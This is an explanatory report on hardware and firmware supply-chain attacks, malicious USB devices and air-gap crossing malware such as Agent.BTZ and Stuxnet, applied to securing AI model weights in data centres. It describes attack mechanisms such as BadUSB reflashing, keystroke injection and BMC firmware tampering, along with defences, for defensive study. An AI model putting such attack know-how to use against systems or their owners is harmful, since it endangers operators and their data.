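# Hardware supply-chain attacks, from malicious USB devices to server firmware, and the security of AI training infrastructure

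## Hardware, firmware and the parts of an AI cluster

A hardware supply-chain attack compromises a computer system through a part, device or firmware that someone altered before or during delivery, installation or repair. The attack takes effect when the owner buys the part and plugs it in. Firmware is the software stored in a device's chips, and it runs below or beside the operating system. Almost every component of a modern computer has firmware, including the mainboard, the drives and the network card.

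Hardware supply-chain attacks are a particular concern for AI companies because their most valuable asset, a model's weights, sits in data centres full of components that other companies designed, built, shipped and serviced. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with the model's architecture they are enough to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

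Official definitions differ in breadth. The Department of Energy's *Supply Chain Threat Definitions* (2014) describe the information technology supply chain as a worldwide network of organisations, people, processes, products and services, which includes repair contractors as well as chip factories. The *supply chain attack* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers attacks at any point in a system's life and includes the target's own logistics department. NIST's entry on supply-chain risk management, *SCRM*, is stricter and refers to vulnerabilities or implants (malicious hardware or firmware that gives an attacker lasting access) "inserted prior to installation". That wording excludes a doctored board fitted by a technician two years after installation, but the replacement board is itself a new delivery, which is a good reason to count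 repair.

### Where someone can alter a device

A chip begins as a design, in which engineers describe its circuits in code and often license whole blocks from other firms. Anyone who can edit that code can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that every finished chip will then contain. An attacker can also add one at the factory that turns the design into silicon. Factory tests mostly check that a chip does what it should, so a chip can pass them if its Trojan stays dormant.

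The maker or a subcontractor then writes firmware into the device's memory. Firmware is far easier to change than silicon, and an attacker who can get into the maker's update system can change it years later. At assembly, a contract manufacturer mounts chips on boards and could swap or add one. During shipping, an attacker can open the box, alter the device and reseal the box, which is known as interdiction. Interdiction reaches one chosen buyer but requires physical access to that buyer's parcel, while earlier alterations reach many buyers, most of whom the attacker does not care about.

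Installation brings in outside staff who mount the servers, load firmware updates and set the first passwords. Repair matters more in an AI cluster than in an office because the machines break so often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes hardware failures that occur daily and sometimes hourly. Each failure can bring in a replacement part, a technician or both. At disposal, RAND points out, discarded storage devices that haven't been wiped give an attacker an easy, low-risk opportunity. A discarded part can also return to the market as refurbished, with whatever firmware its last owner left on it.

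Hardware buyers see little of the supply chain behind their products. Eclypsium, which has a commercial interest because it sells firmware defences, describes how a laptop maker buys drives and USB-C adapters without needing to know how they work inside. Each company in the chain lacks a view of its suppliers' suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson think the rush for AI hardware has made the problem worse, leaving a supply chain that is concentrated and poorly secured. They cite named incidents for software supply chains, such as the malicious package that reached users of the machine-learning library PyTorch in December 2022, but none for hardware.

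### Malicious files, weak firmware and rigged devices

People often use "infected USB stick" for three different problems. The simplest is a malicious document or program saved on a stick that works as its maker intended. A scanner may find the file, and erasing the stick removes it.

Weak firmware is a defect that exists in an otherwise ordinary device before anyone attacks it. For example, the chip that runs a drive may accept new firmware from anyone, or a server's remote-control chip may have a bug in its login page.

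A rigged device is one that somebody built or altered for use in an attack. RAND found an $80 USB drive for sale that injects keystrokes into a computer, and a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that provides remote control. Scanning the files on such a drive doesn't help, because the malicious part is in the electronics or firmware.

Only the rigged device is a hardware supply-chain attack in the strict sense, and only if it arrives through a supplier, a carrier or a service provider. If an attacker leaves the same $180 cable in a car park, RAND classes the act as malicious placement of a portable device, a form of unauthorised physical access. RAND puts the attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, under the same broad heading, but as direct physical access to sensitive systems. Malicious files that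 a factory loads by accident or on purpose come through the supply chain, but they are a software compromise. Weak firmware is a product flaw and becomes part of an attack only when somebody exploits it.

Malicious files and weak firmware also belong in this account, because an attacker can use a malicious file to exploit weak firmware and leave a rigged device behind. For example, some cloud providers rent out whole physical servers, an arrangement called "bare metal", and Guo and Tomlinson name it as one way for an attacker to gain enough control to tamper with a server's startup firmware. If the provider does not restore that firmware between customers, the next customer receives an altered machine from a trusted supplier. For that customer it is a supply-chain attack, although nobody tampered with the server at the factory or in transit.

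### Inside one AI server

When a technician connects a server to power, the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts first. The BMC is a small computer on the server's board that lets administrators control the machine remotely, whatever the operating system is doing. It has its own network connection for this purpose. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC can switch the server off and on, change its startup settings, install firmware and control how it boots.

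The boot chip, a small flash memory on the same board, holds the UEFI firmware, which starts the hardware and loads the operating system. The main processors run this firmware before anything on the drives, so replacing every drive and reinstalling the operating system does not remove an implant in the boot chip.

The UEFI has to be checked before it runs, and that process starts from a root of trust, a component assumed to be correct. Typically, a chip with a fixed program and a built-in key checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Each check relies on the one before it, so an attacker who controls the root can get altered firmware past every later check.

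The main processors mostly organise the work, while accelerators do the heavy arithmetic. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. A training server commonly has eight GPUs. During training, high-bandwidth memory in the same package as each accelerator holds weights, training data and gradients, the corrections computed at each training step. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators.

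Network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster. Some are data processing units (DPUs), which have their own processors and operating system and are in effect additional computers inside the server. The drives also contain small processors with firmware.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets these devices read and write the server's memory themselves, because they would be too slow if the main processor had to copy every byte. Software gives the device an address and a length, and the device moves the data. A network card with malicious firmware could use the same mechanism to read memory it should not be able to read. The main restraint is the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory each device may reach, but its protection depends on how the operator has configured it. Training clusters depend for speed on remote DMA, which lets a card in one server read or write another server's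 memory over the network without involving that server's processor.

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres, and say it can happen in the BMC, the UEFI, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers. They rank it this high because the firmware has high privileges, runs beneath most security software and survives reinstalling the operating system. They do not count incidents, so the ranking is a judgement about what an attacker could do.

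### The cluster and where its weights lie

Guo and Tomlinson's draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, adapting an earlier NIST scheme for scientific supercomputers. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and held it open for comment until 25 September. It leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain itself, which separate work is to cover.

The computing zone contains the servers just described. Links such as NVLink connect accelerators within a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand connects the racks, so tens of thousands of accelerators can train one model. The storage zone holds training data and saved models on several tiers of drives. Much of it is object storage, which keeps each item as a unit with its own identifier and suits very large collections.

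Users, administrators and outside data enter through the access zone. It includes the AI gateway, which routes customers' requests to servers, and the data transfer nodes, which move large files in and out. The management zone schedules jobs, configures machines, keeps logs and monitors for intrusions. Every server's baseboard management controller (BMC) connects to the management zone over a separate network, so anyone who controls this zone has a route to every server's firmware.

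Weights are present in other parts of the cluster besides storage. Accelerators hold them while computing. During training, servers constantly exchange gradients and updated weights, and they periodically save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model from which the run can resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson do not specify which copies operators encrypt. The states below follow from how training works and from the measures that RAND lists for its security levels, which run from SL1 (weakest protection) to SL5 (strongest).

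| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (computing zone) | Unencrypted in ordinary use; RAND asks for confidential computing at SL4, when available |
| Server main memory (computing zone) | Usually unencrypted while a checkpoint loads or saves |
| Links between accelerators and between servers (computing zone) | In transit; unencrypted unless the operator encrypts the link |
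| Drives inside the servers (computing zone) | Stored checkpoints; encrypted if the operator turns encryption on |
| Object and file storage (storage zone) | Encrypted on a best-effort basis at SL1, with all keys in a key management system at SL2 |
| Cables between data centres that train together | In transit; encrypted at SL2 |
| Data transfer nodes (access zone) | In transit when the company moves a model in or out |
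| AI gateway (access zone) | Normally none; prompts and answers pass through |
| Management zone | Normally none, but control over the machines that hold them |
| Researchers' laptops | Sometimes stored there; ruled out at SL2 |

Confidential computing runs code in a hardware-isolated area with encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. RAND's SL2 rule is that weights should not travel over public or unencrypted channels. Read literally, the rule covers the links inside a cluster as well as the cables between sites, and encryption is most likely to slow traffic on the links inside. The entry on laptops comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, who expected companies to phase the practice out.

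Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a drive. It does much less against a tampered part inside a running server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND notes more generally that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access, who can install something that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

An air gap removes the network route to a protected system by keeping it disconnected from all outside networks. A company could in principle train a model behind one, but a model that serves customers over the internet needs some path to them. Air gaps also leak in practice. One expert told RAND that on classified networks that test for leaks automatically, unintended communication happened about 300 times a year. People also still carry software updates, data and spare parts across the gap.

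### Attackers and security levels

A cluster's security depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study about protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions. Each row gives the rough upper limit for one operation.

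| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, with less money but more access | SL3 |
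| OC4 | 100 people of varied professions, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has more resources than the billion dollars suggests, because the definition also includes infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The claims made for each security level get weaker towards the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while for SL5 the claim is only that one could plausibly say the system thwarts most top-priority operations.

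Hardware attacks are mostly the work of the more capable classes of attacker. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated hardware supply-chain compromise as much harder for OC1 and OC2 than software supply-chain compromise, because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. An amateur with a $1,000 budget can easily afford the $180 cable. The difficult step is getting a rigged part into a server that holds weights, and a state can use its postal service, its customs officers or a local manufacturer for that.

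These are expert judgements, and the 32 people RAND interviewed for the 2024 study disagreed. Their views on ordinary hacking were fairly similar, but their ratings of supply-chain attacks varied widely. They disagreed even more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measured quantities.

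There is little public information on which security levels AI companies have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. That estimate is now well over a year old. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 data centre for running finished models, provided the operator accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. The report proposes a design and recommends prototypes. Those conditions would be much harder to meet in a training cluster, where researchers change the software constantly and technicians replace parts every day.

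## How a malicious USB device takes over a computer

Keyboards, drives, cameras, network adapters and chargers all fit the same USB port. The computer relies on each device's own firmware to report what kind of device it is. Many USB attacks use firmware that reports a false type.

### From plug to driver

*SoK*, a 2018 survey of USB attacks and defences by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, describes the exchange, called enumeration. The computer, or host, first detects a change of voltage on the port's data pins. It then requests the device's descriptors, short records that give a manufacturer, vendor number, product number and serial number. The host resets the device and assigns it an address. Next it requests the device's configurations and the interfaces in each. An interface is a single function, such as storage or a keyboard. The operating system then loads drivers for the interfaces, and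 the device begins to work.

One USB device can present several interfaces. A headset can have interfaces for two speakers, a microphone and a keyboard. It uses the keyboard interface because its volume buttons send keystrokes. An operating system therefore can't simply reject a keyboard interface because it belongs to another kind of product.

The host cannot verify the descriptors it receives in this exchange, because whoever wrote the device's firmware chose them and the host has no independent record of what the device is. Once the host has loaded the keyboard driver, it treats each keystroke as if the logged-in user had typed it. Tian and colleagues call this "trust by default" and trace it to the aim of making devices work as soon as someone plugs them in.

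The first USB specifications do not contain the word "security". As late as 2014, the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), the industry body behind the standard, held that security was outside the scope of the specification and that consumers should make sure their devices came from a trusted source. Tian and colleagues object that consumers could not do this because they had no way to establish a device's identity or origin.

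### BadUSB

In the 2014 conference talk *BadUSB*, Nohl, Krißler and Lell of the security consultancy SRLabs described the USB stick as a small computer. It has a processor, a startup program and controller firmware as well as the flash memory that holds the user's files, but the user sees only the storage. The researchers showed that many controller chips accept new firmware from anyone, so an attacker can rewrite an ordinary stick's firmware to add functions its maker never intended.

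SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* describes what a USB device with rewritten firmware can pose as. As a keyboard, it can type commands with the logged-in user's rights, for example to copy files out or install malware. That malware can then rewrite the firmware of other USB devices connected to the computer. As a network card, the device can redirect the computer's traffic by changing the DNS setting, which determines where the computer looks up internet addresses. A USB stick can also detect that a computer is starting up and act as a boot disk, loading a small virus that infects the operating system before it runs. This attack needs no logged-in user, but it works only if the computer allows booting from USB.

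An infection is difficult to remove because reinstalling the operating system does not change the peripherals' firmware, and the USB stick that holds the installation files may also be infected. SRLabs concluded that infected computers and their peripherals "can never be trusted again".

That verdict does not hold for all USB devices. Later in 2014, Nohl's team checked the specifications of controller chips from eight leading vendors, then took apart 30 devices and tried to reprogram them. Threatpost reported that about half were reprogrammable in each exercise, and the vulnerable devices included chargers. Plugable's *What BadUSB Is and Isn’t* (2014) objected to the alarm in the press because the attack works only on devices with updatable firmware. Plugable makes USB devices, so it had an interest in calming buyers, though its founder had managed USB development at Microsoft. The team's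 figures, now twelve years old, support Plugable's point, but Slate (2014) noted that it was nearly impossible to tell the safe devices from the unsafe ones without opening each of them.

### Devices built to attack, driver bugs and electrical damage

An attacker can reflash an ordinary device only if that model has weak firmware. The change is hard to notice because the device looks the same and can keep working as usual. Tian and colleagues cite Psychson, a project that added a keyboard function to a storage stick, and iSeeYou, which altered a webcam's firmware so that its indicator light stayed off.

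An attacker can buy or build an attack device instead of searching for a weak model. The USB Rubber Ducky, a tool for security testers, registers as a keyboard. Other products hide their electronics in a charging cable. TURNIPSCHOOL, a cable modelled on a US National Security Agency implant, has a radio transmitter in the plastic around its connector. Software on the computer can use this radio to send out data or receive commands. These tools are cheap. Eclypsium points to a project that turns an $11.99 circuit board into a BadUSB device.

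Some malicious devices exploit bugs in the host's drivers by sending malformed data, which can let the attacker run code in the core of the operating system. In 2017 syzkaller, a program that searches for bugs by feeding software unexpected input, found more than 40 in the Linux kernel's USB drivers. Attackers can exploit some of these bugs during enumeration. In those cases, Tian and colleagues write, physically connecting the device is the only barrier to compromise. A locked screen would not protect a host that still enumerates new devices while locked.

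The USB Killer is a sabotage device that charges its capacitors from the port's power supply, discharges them into the data lines at negative 200 volts, and repeats the cycle until somebody removes it or the machine breaks. Simpler hardware, such as a keylogger fitted between a keyboard and the port, only records data.

### CVE-2025-4371 and the need for physical access

An attacker can sometimes use a USB device already attached to the computer instead of bringing one, as two Eclypsium researchers, Jesse Michael and Mickey Shkatov, demonstrated in August 2025. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-4371, affected two Lenovo webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD. Both run Linux on a chip from the Chinese company SigmaStar. Linux includes a feature that lets a device present itself to a computer as almost any kind of USB peripheral, and the webcams installed new firmware without checking a signature.

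An attacker who had broken into the computer over the internet could therefore rewrite the webcam's firmware through the USB cable. The webcam would still take pictures, but it could also type commands. If the owner wiped the computer and reinstalled everything, the webcam could infect it again. The webcam could also infect the next computer someone connected it to.

Lenovo, the device's maker, rated the danger as medium and wrote of an attacker "with physical access". OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025) records a score of 6.8 out of 10 on that basis, and no known exploitation as of August 2025. Eclypsium's researchers also describe a remote attack. Their account fits the mechanism better, since the connected computer sends the firmware update and an attacker may control that computer remotely. SecurityWeek names a Linux kernel flaw, already exploited by attackers, as one possible way to take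 control of the computer.

The remote route still requires that earlier break-in, after which the webcam gives the attacker a way to stay and to spread. Eclypsium believes its demonstration was the first to show that an attacker could turn a harmless, already attached USB device into a malicious one. SRLabs had described the same route in general terms in 2014, when it warned that malware could infect other peripherals on a computer. Eclypsium showed it working on named products.

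Lenovo fixed the flaw in firmware version 4.8.0. Eclypsium found other webcams with similar hardware and suspects that some share the weakness, but had not confirmed this. Operators therefore need to do more than control who can reach a USB port. Peripherals that are already connected also need signed firmware, and they need to be inspected or replaced after a break-in.

### Do people plug them in?

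The best evidence that people plug in USB drives they find comes from an experiment at the University of Illinois, published in 2016 by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues as *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. Over three days in April 2015, eight students dropped 297 drives on the campus, often after pretending to tie their shoelaces. They left them in 30 locations, including car parks, corridors and classrooms, at different times of day. Some drives had no label, while others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files were harmless web pages that fetched an image from the researchers' server when opened, so the researchers could tell that the drive was in use.

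People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). The median time from drop to opening was 6.9 hours, and someone plugged in the first drive within six minutes. Tempting labels made no significant difference. People opened files on 29% of the drives with a return address, compared with 45% of the unlabelled ones, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The researchers suspect that finders who wanted to return the drive had no need to open the files.

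Fewer than half of those who opened a file agreed to answer a survey. Of those who did, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. Most (68%) had taken no precautions. Ten people had scanned the drive with antivirus software, and five had tried to protect their own equipment by sacrificing a personal computer or by using a university machine, which moves the risk to the university.

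Tischer and colleagues treat 45% and 98% as the lower and upper bounds of the attack's success. The lower figure is more useful, because the upper one assumes that everyone who took a drive connected it. For BadUSB the true rate could be somewhat above 45%, because a fake keyboard starts typing once the computer has accepted it, even if nobody opens a file. Tian and colleagues cite a 2006 security test in which staff plugged in 75% of the scattered drives, and a Department of Homeland Security experiment in which the rate was 60%, or 90% when the drives carried a government logo. Tischer and colleagues cite a master's thesis that found about 37%, but they knew of no earlier peer-reviewed study, so all three earlier results deserve less weight. None of these studies tested trained staff in a data centre.

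The Record's *FBI*, a news report on an official alert, describes how the criminal group FIN7 mailed malicious USB devices to US transport, insurance and defence firms from August 2021. Some parcels appeared to come from the US health department and contained letters about COVID-19 guidelines. Others looked like Amazon gifts, with a thank-you note and a counterfeit gift card. The devices registered as keyboards and typed commands that downloaded malware. In cases the FBI investigated, the attackers gained administrator rights, moved through the network and deployed ransomware.

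An earlier wave came to light in 2020, when the security firm Trustwave found such a device at a US hospitality company. According to a UCLA security office notice, *The FIN7 Cyber Actors Targeting US Businesses through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks*, parcels in that campaign went to staff in human resources, IT and executive management, and sometimes included a teddy bear. The FBI did not say how many parcels were sent or how many companies were infected, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

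### Which defences work against which device

The table shows how well each common defence protects against the main variants, based on Tian and colleagues' comparison of defences and on how each attack works.

| Defence | Ordinary device, reflashed | Device built to attack | Driver exploit | Electrical damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Misses the firmware; may catch malware that arrives later | Same | May catch later malware | No |
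| Allow-list by device identity | Weak; the device can copy an approved identity | Weak, for the same reason | Weak; some bugs trigger during enumeration | No |
| USB storage disabled by policy | Stops file access only | Stops file access only | Only if the bug is in the storage driver | No |
| Port physically blocked | Yes, unless the device is already attached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keystroke timing | Partial, and only for fake keyboards | Same | No | No |
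| Signed device firmware | Yes, if the chip enforces it and the key is safe | No | No, if the attacker made the device | No |
| USB authentication | Only if something also verifies the firmware | Only if the host refuses devices without valid certificates | Little | Some help with bad chargers and cables |

SRLabs points out that antivirus software can't read the firmware inside a USB device. Monitoring the device's behaviour works little better, because an infected stick that starts acting as a keyboard looks the same as a real keyboard the user has just plugged in.

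A more basic fault of allow-lists is that they identify a device by vendor and product numbers that the device itself supplies, so a malicious device can copy an approved device's numbers. The FBI's *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022) advises companies to raise an alert for the one pair of numbers that FIN7's devices used. That alert catches the known devices but will miss new ones if the attackers change the numbers. The FBI also warns that disabling removable storage does not stop these devices, because the computer registers them as keyboards.

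Restricting what a USB device can do is a stronger defence than checking what it claims to be. GoodUSB, a research system, asks the user what a new device is supposed to be and loads only the matching drivers, so a supposed storage stick can't act as a keyboard. This doesn't help when the user expects a keyboard and the keyboard is malicious. USBFILTER, another research system, can tie rules to a physical port, which a device can't fake. Tian and colleagues rate this kind of USB firewall as the most powerful defence in their survey, but some of them also built USBFILTER. An operator could likewise block all keyboards on a server that never needs a local one.

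Physically blocking USB ports, for example with the glue that Tian and colleagues mention, is crude but works. It stops new devices of every kind, including the USB Killer, for which they found no other defence in the literature. It does not protect against a webcam or keyboard that is already connected, and someone can unplug an existing device to free its port.

A computer can try to detect a fake keyboard from the timing of its keystrokes. Early detectors looked for unusual speed, and attackers can evade them by making the device type more slowly. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, used only how long each key is held down and the gap before the next one. They compared 18,816 human typing sessions with machine-typed versions of the same text, produced by about ten methods of imitating human rhythm. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation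 of human and machine), their best mixed detector, given 70 keystrokes, scored above 0.9 against most of the methods but only about 0.71 against two fairly simple ones. More elaborate imitation was not reliably harder to detect.

The results are promising but far from a working product. Lotto and colleagues did not replay the typing through real USB hardware or measure how often the detector would mistake a real user for an attack. Seventy keystrokes is also about one line of text, so a harmful command may run before the detector raises an alarm. Their paper points to a simpler protection, which is to lock the machine and offer nothing useful before login, so that a fake keyboard has nowhere to enter commands.

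Firmware signing blocks unauthorised reflashing at the device, because the chip rejects any firmware that lacks the maker's signature. The Lenovo webcams omitted this check. Signing protects buyers only if the maker is trustworthy and keeps its signing key safe. An attacker who builds a device can sign its firmware or leave out the check. *FirmUSB* (2017) proposes analysing the firmware itself for hidden functions, since a device's outward behaviour can't establish what else it can do. However, the firmware can be hard to obtain because makers often don't release it.

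The industry's remedy is USB authentication, in which the host sends the device a random number and the device returns a signed response that the host checks against a certificate from the manufacturer. USB-IF (2019) launched a certificate programme for this protocol, which it described as "optional". Tian and colleagues had already tested the first version of the specification with a program that searches protocols for logical flaws. They found that a malicious device could imitate one whose certificate the host had stored from an earlier check. When they removed stored certificates from the model, malicious firmware could still defeat authentication by using its own certificate and key and adding a keyboard function. Authentication worked as promised only when they assumed that something else had verified the firmware. It also fails if the host accepts older devices that can't authenticate,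 which few organisations will want to throw away.

To move the check earlier, de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues built startup firmware that authenticates USB devices and internal cards and refuses those not on its approved list (*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, 2026). The firmware uses SPDM, a protocol for checking the identity of hardware. The check added 13% to the instructions that the firmware executed and 8% to its processor cycles. They tested it in emulation, so it is still unproven on real servers with real devices.

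### USB ports in a data centre

The front panel is the most obvious place to plug a device into a server, but a fake keyboard achieves little there in normal operation because the server usually shows a login prompt, if it shows anything. The attack can get further if somebody has left a session open, a driver has a bug or the server restarts. Machines in an AI cluster fail often, so a USB stick left in a port would soon have a chance to pose as a boot disk during a restart. SRLabs recommends setting a password on the startup settings and booting only from the internal drive. Operators can also disable the front ports in the startup settings or block them physically. A USB Killer could still disable a server with an open port, though a cluster with thousands of servers would survive the loss of one.

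A crash cart is a greater risk than a bare USB port. It is a trolley with a screen and keyboard that a technician wheels to a server that has stopped responding over the network. Technicians may plug the same keyboard into dozens of servers in a month, and they are likely to log in with high privileges each time. A keylogger in the keyboard's cable could collect those passwords, and a tampered keyboard could type its own commands after the login. Function-based rules don't help because the server is supposed to accept this keyboard. Operators can use crash carts less by working through the baseboard management controller (BMC), but a BMC can present virtual USB devices to its server, so a malicious keyboard doesn't have to be a physical device.

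Technicians' laptops travel between sites, and many belong to outside contractors. Technicians use them to load firmware updates and connect directly to equipment, and they plug in whatever USB sticks, chargers and adapters the job requires. An infected peripheral plugged into a laptop at one customer's site could do damage at another's.

Administrators' workstations are the best target for a fake keyboard. They stay logged in for much of the day and have webcams, headsets and docking stations attached. FIN7 mailed its parcels to IT staff, among others. Commands sent by the fake keyboard run with the administrator's rights. If the workstation has access to the management zone, the attacker can reach the BMC of every server in the cluster without entering the data hall.

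## How removable media carry attacks across an air gap

People usually carry updates, documents and data across an air gap on USB drives, discs or laptops, and attackers use these too. An ordinary drive with a malicious file on it is enough, so they don't need BadUSB firmware. The attack is therefore a software compromise, but it often enters through a supplier or contractor whose drive the isolated site has to accept.

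### The crossing cycle

The security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known framework for crossing air gaps. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, and ESET sells protection against such malware. It calls most of the frameworks "connected", meaning that the attackers run the whole operation remotely through a computer with internet access. A connected framework goes through six steps.

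1. **Infect a connected machine.** The attackers break into an internet-connected computer, typically with a malicious email or a USB worm, a program that copies itself from drive to drive. The effort is wasted if nobody carries data from that computer to the isolated network.
2. **Wait for a drive.** A program on the computer watches for a USB drive and copies malware onto it. This fails if staff keep separate drives for the isolated side.
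3. **Cross.** Somebody carries the drive over. The attackers can't control when this happens, and a scan at the boundary may find the malware.
4. **Run on the isolated side.** Some malware starts by itself through a flaw in Windows. Other malware needs a user to open a disguised file. Patches stop the automatic route, and the user may never click.
5. **Collect.** The malware searches for files and hides copies on the drive. It can't do so if the drive is read-only or full.
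6. **Return.** When the drive next meets the infected connected machine, a program there sends the files to the attackers. If staff wipe or destroy the drive first, the attackers get nothing.

Attackers hide data on removable media in several ways. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a set of slides for a conference talk, shows a directory entry that Windows treats as invalid, which hides the modules, commands and stolen data stored behind it. Another method appends stolen data to ordinary Word documents, which the user then carries across the air gap.

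About half the frameworks work in one direction only. Their programs steal a fixed selection of files, and the attackers can't change the instructions afterwards. In the others, the drive carries commands in on its next trip, although most of these frameworks accept only a few simple ones. ESET also found a rarer "offline" type that involves no internet-connected computer. Instead, a person on site appears to prepare the drive, run the malware and bring the drive back.

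### Agent.BTZ in US military networks

In 2008 someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, according to *Defending a New Domain* by Lynn (2010), then deputy defence secretary. The malware, Agent.BTZ, spread through a US Central Command network on both classified and unclassified systems. According to *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Defense Department report of a later talk, the malware crossed when someone used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, Lynn said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

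Agent.BTZ placed a small file called autorun.inf on each drive, and Windows at the time could read such a file and start the program it named. Each infected computer could then infect the next drive plugged into it.

After a few days of investigation in October 2008, a National Security Agency team judged the breach serious, according to Nakashima's *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011). The worm had reached JWICS, the network for top-secret material, according to the emptywheel blog post *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, which draws on her account. The Pentagon banned removable drives, switched off autorun and spent nearly 14 months cleaning its networks. The ban did not last in practice. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst behind the 2010 WikiLeaks disclosures, was suspected of copying entire databases to removable media, according to the same post.

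Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that some of the troops who had contained the worm found this claim hard to support. A 2016 US government report linked Agent.BTZ to Russian intelligence, but ESET says experts still disagree about attributing it to Turla, the group usually named. If the doubters are right, the case is more worrying for defenders, because the worm got into the Pentagon's top-secret network without anyone aiming it there.

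The origin of the drive is also uncertain. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news item, traces the incident to flash drives from a nearby stall. That would make it a small supply-chain attack, but Lynn does not say where the drive came from. Lynn wrote that the program was "poised to deliver operational plans", which describes what it could have done and does not establish that secrets got out.

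### Stuxnet's route to Natanz

Stuxnet was built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. It looked for particular Siemens industrial controllers and changed how they ran the machines, while showing operators normal readings. It carried its own instructions, so it could do its damage without contacting its makers.

The best evidence of the worm's route is the record in each copy of the computers it had passed through. The security firm Symantec collected 3,280 copies for its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) and traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. The Russian security firm Kaspersky identified the five in *Stuxnet: Zero Victims* (2014). Several supplied industrial automation, and one, Kalaye Electric, made centrifuges. The attackers had evidently picked companies whose engineers or files were likely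 to reach the plant.

These records cover the 2009 and 2010 versions. The 2009 version spread on USB drives with an autorun.inf file, as Agent.BTZ had. In March 2010 the attackers added an exploit for a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut icons, so that just viewing the drive's contents could start the worm. But USB drives may not have been the first carrier, even at the suppliers. The worm reached the first company, Foolad Technic, within hours of being compiled. Kaspersky thought this was too fast for someone to have loaded it onto a drive and delivered it, and suspected another method.

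How the attack first entered Natanz is much less certain. Symantec later found an older version of Stuxnet, in circulation by November 2007, that spread through infected Siemens project files and closed valves on the centrifuges. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that a man recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped bring the malware into the plant. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, identified him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who died in 2009, and reported that the malware had been inside a water pump he installed. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner objected that a water pump can't carry Stuxnet.

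If the pump story were true, Stuxnet would be a hardware supply-chain attack in the strict sense as well as a case of infected media. The story rests largely on unnamed intelligence sources, and no public forensic record from inside Natanz confirms it. Stuxnet's infection of the five companies is well established, but it remains uncertain which person, drive or file carried it across the last gap.

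### Seventeen frameworks, all with USB drives

In 2021, ESET counted 17 frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks, four of which had become public in the first half of 2020. All 17 targeted Windows and used USB drives to move data in or out of the isolated network. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut or autorun files, either to get in or to spread once inside. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using radio, sound or another covert channel, although academics had demonstrated such channels for years. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, ESET research manager Alexis Dorais-Joncas called USB drives the only point of entry anyone had ever observed.

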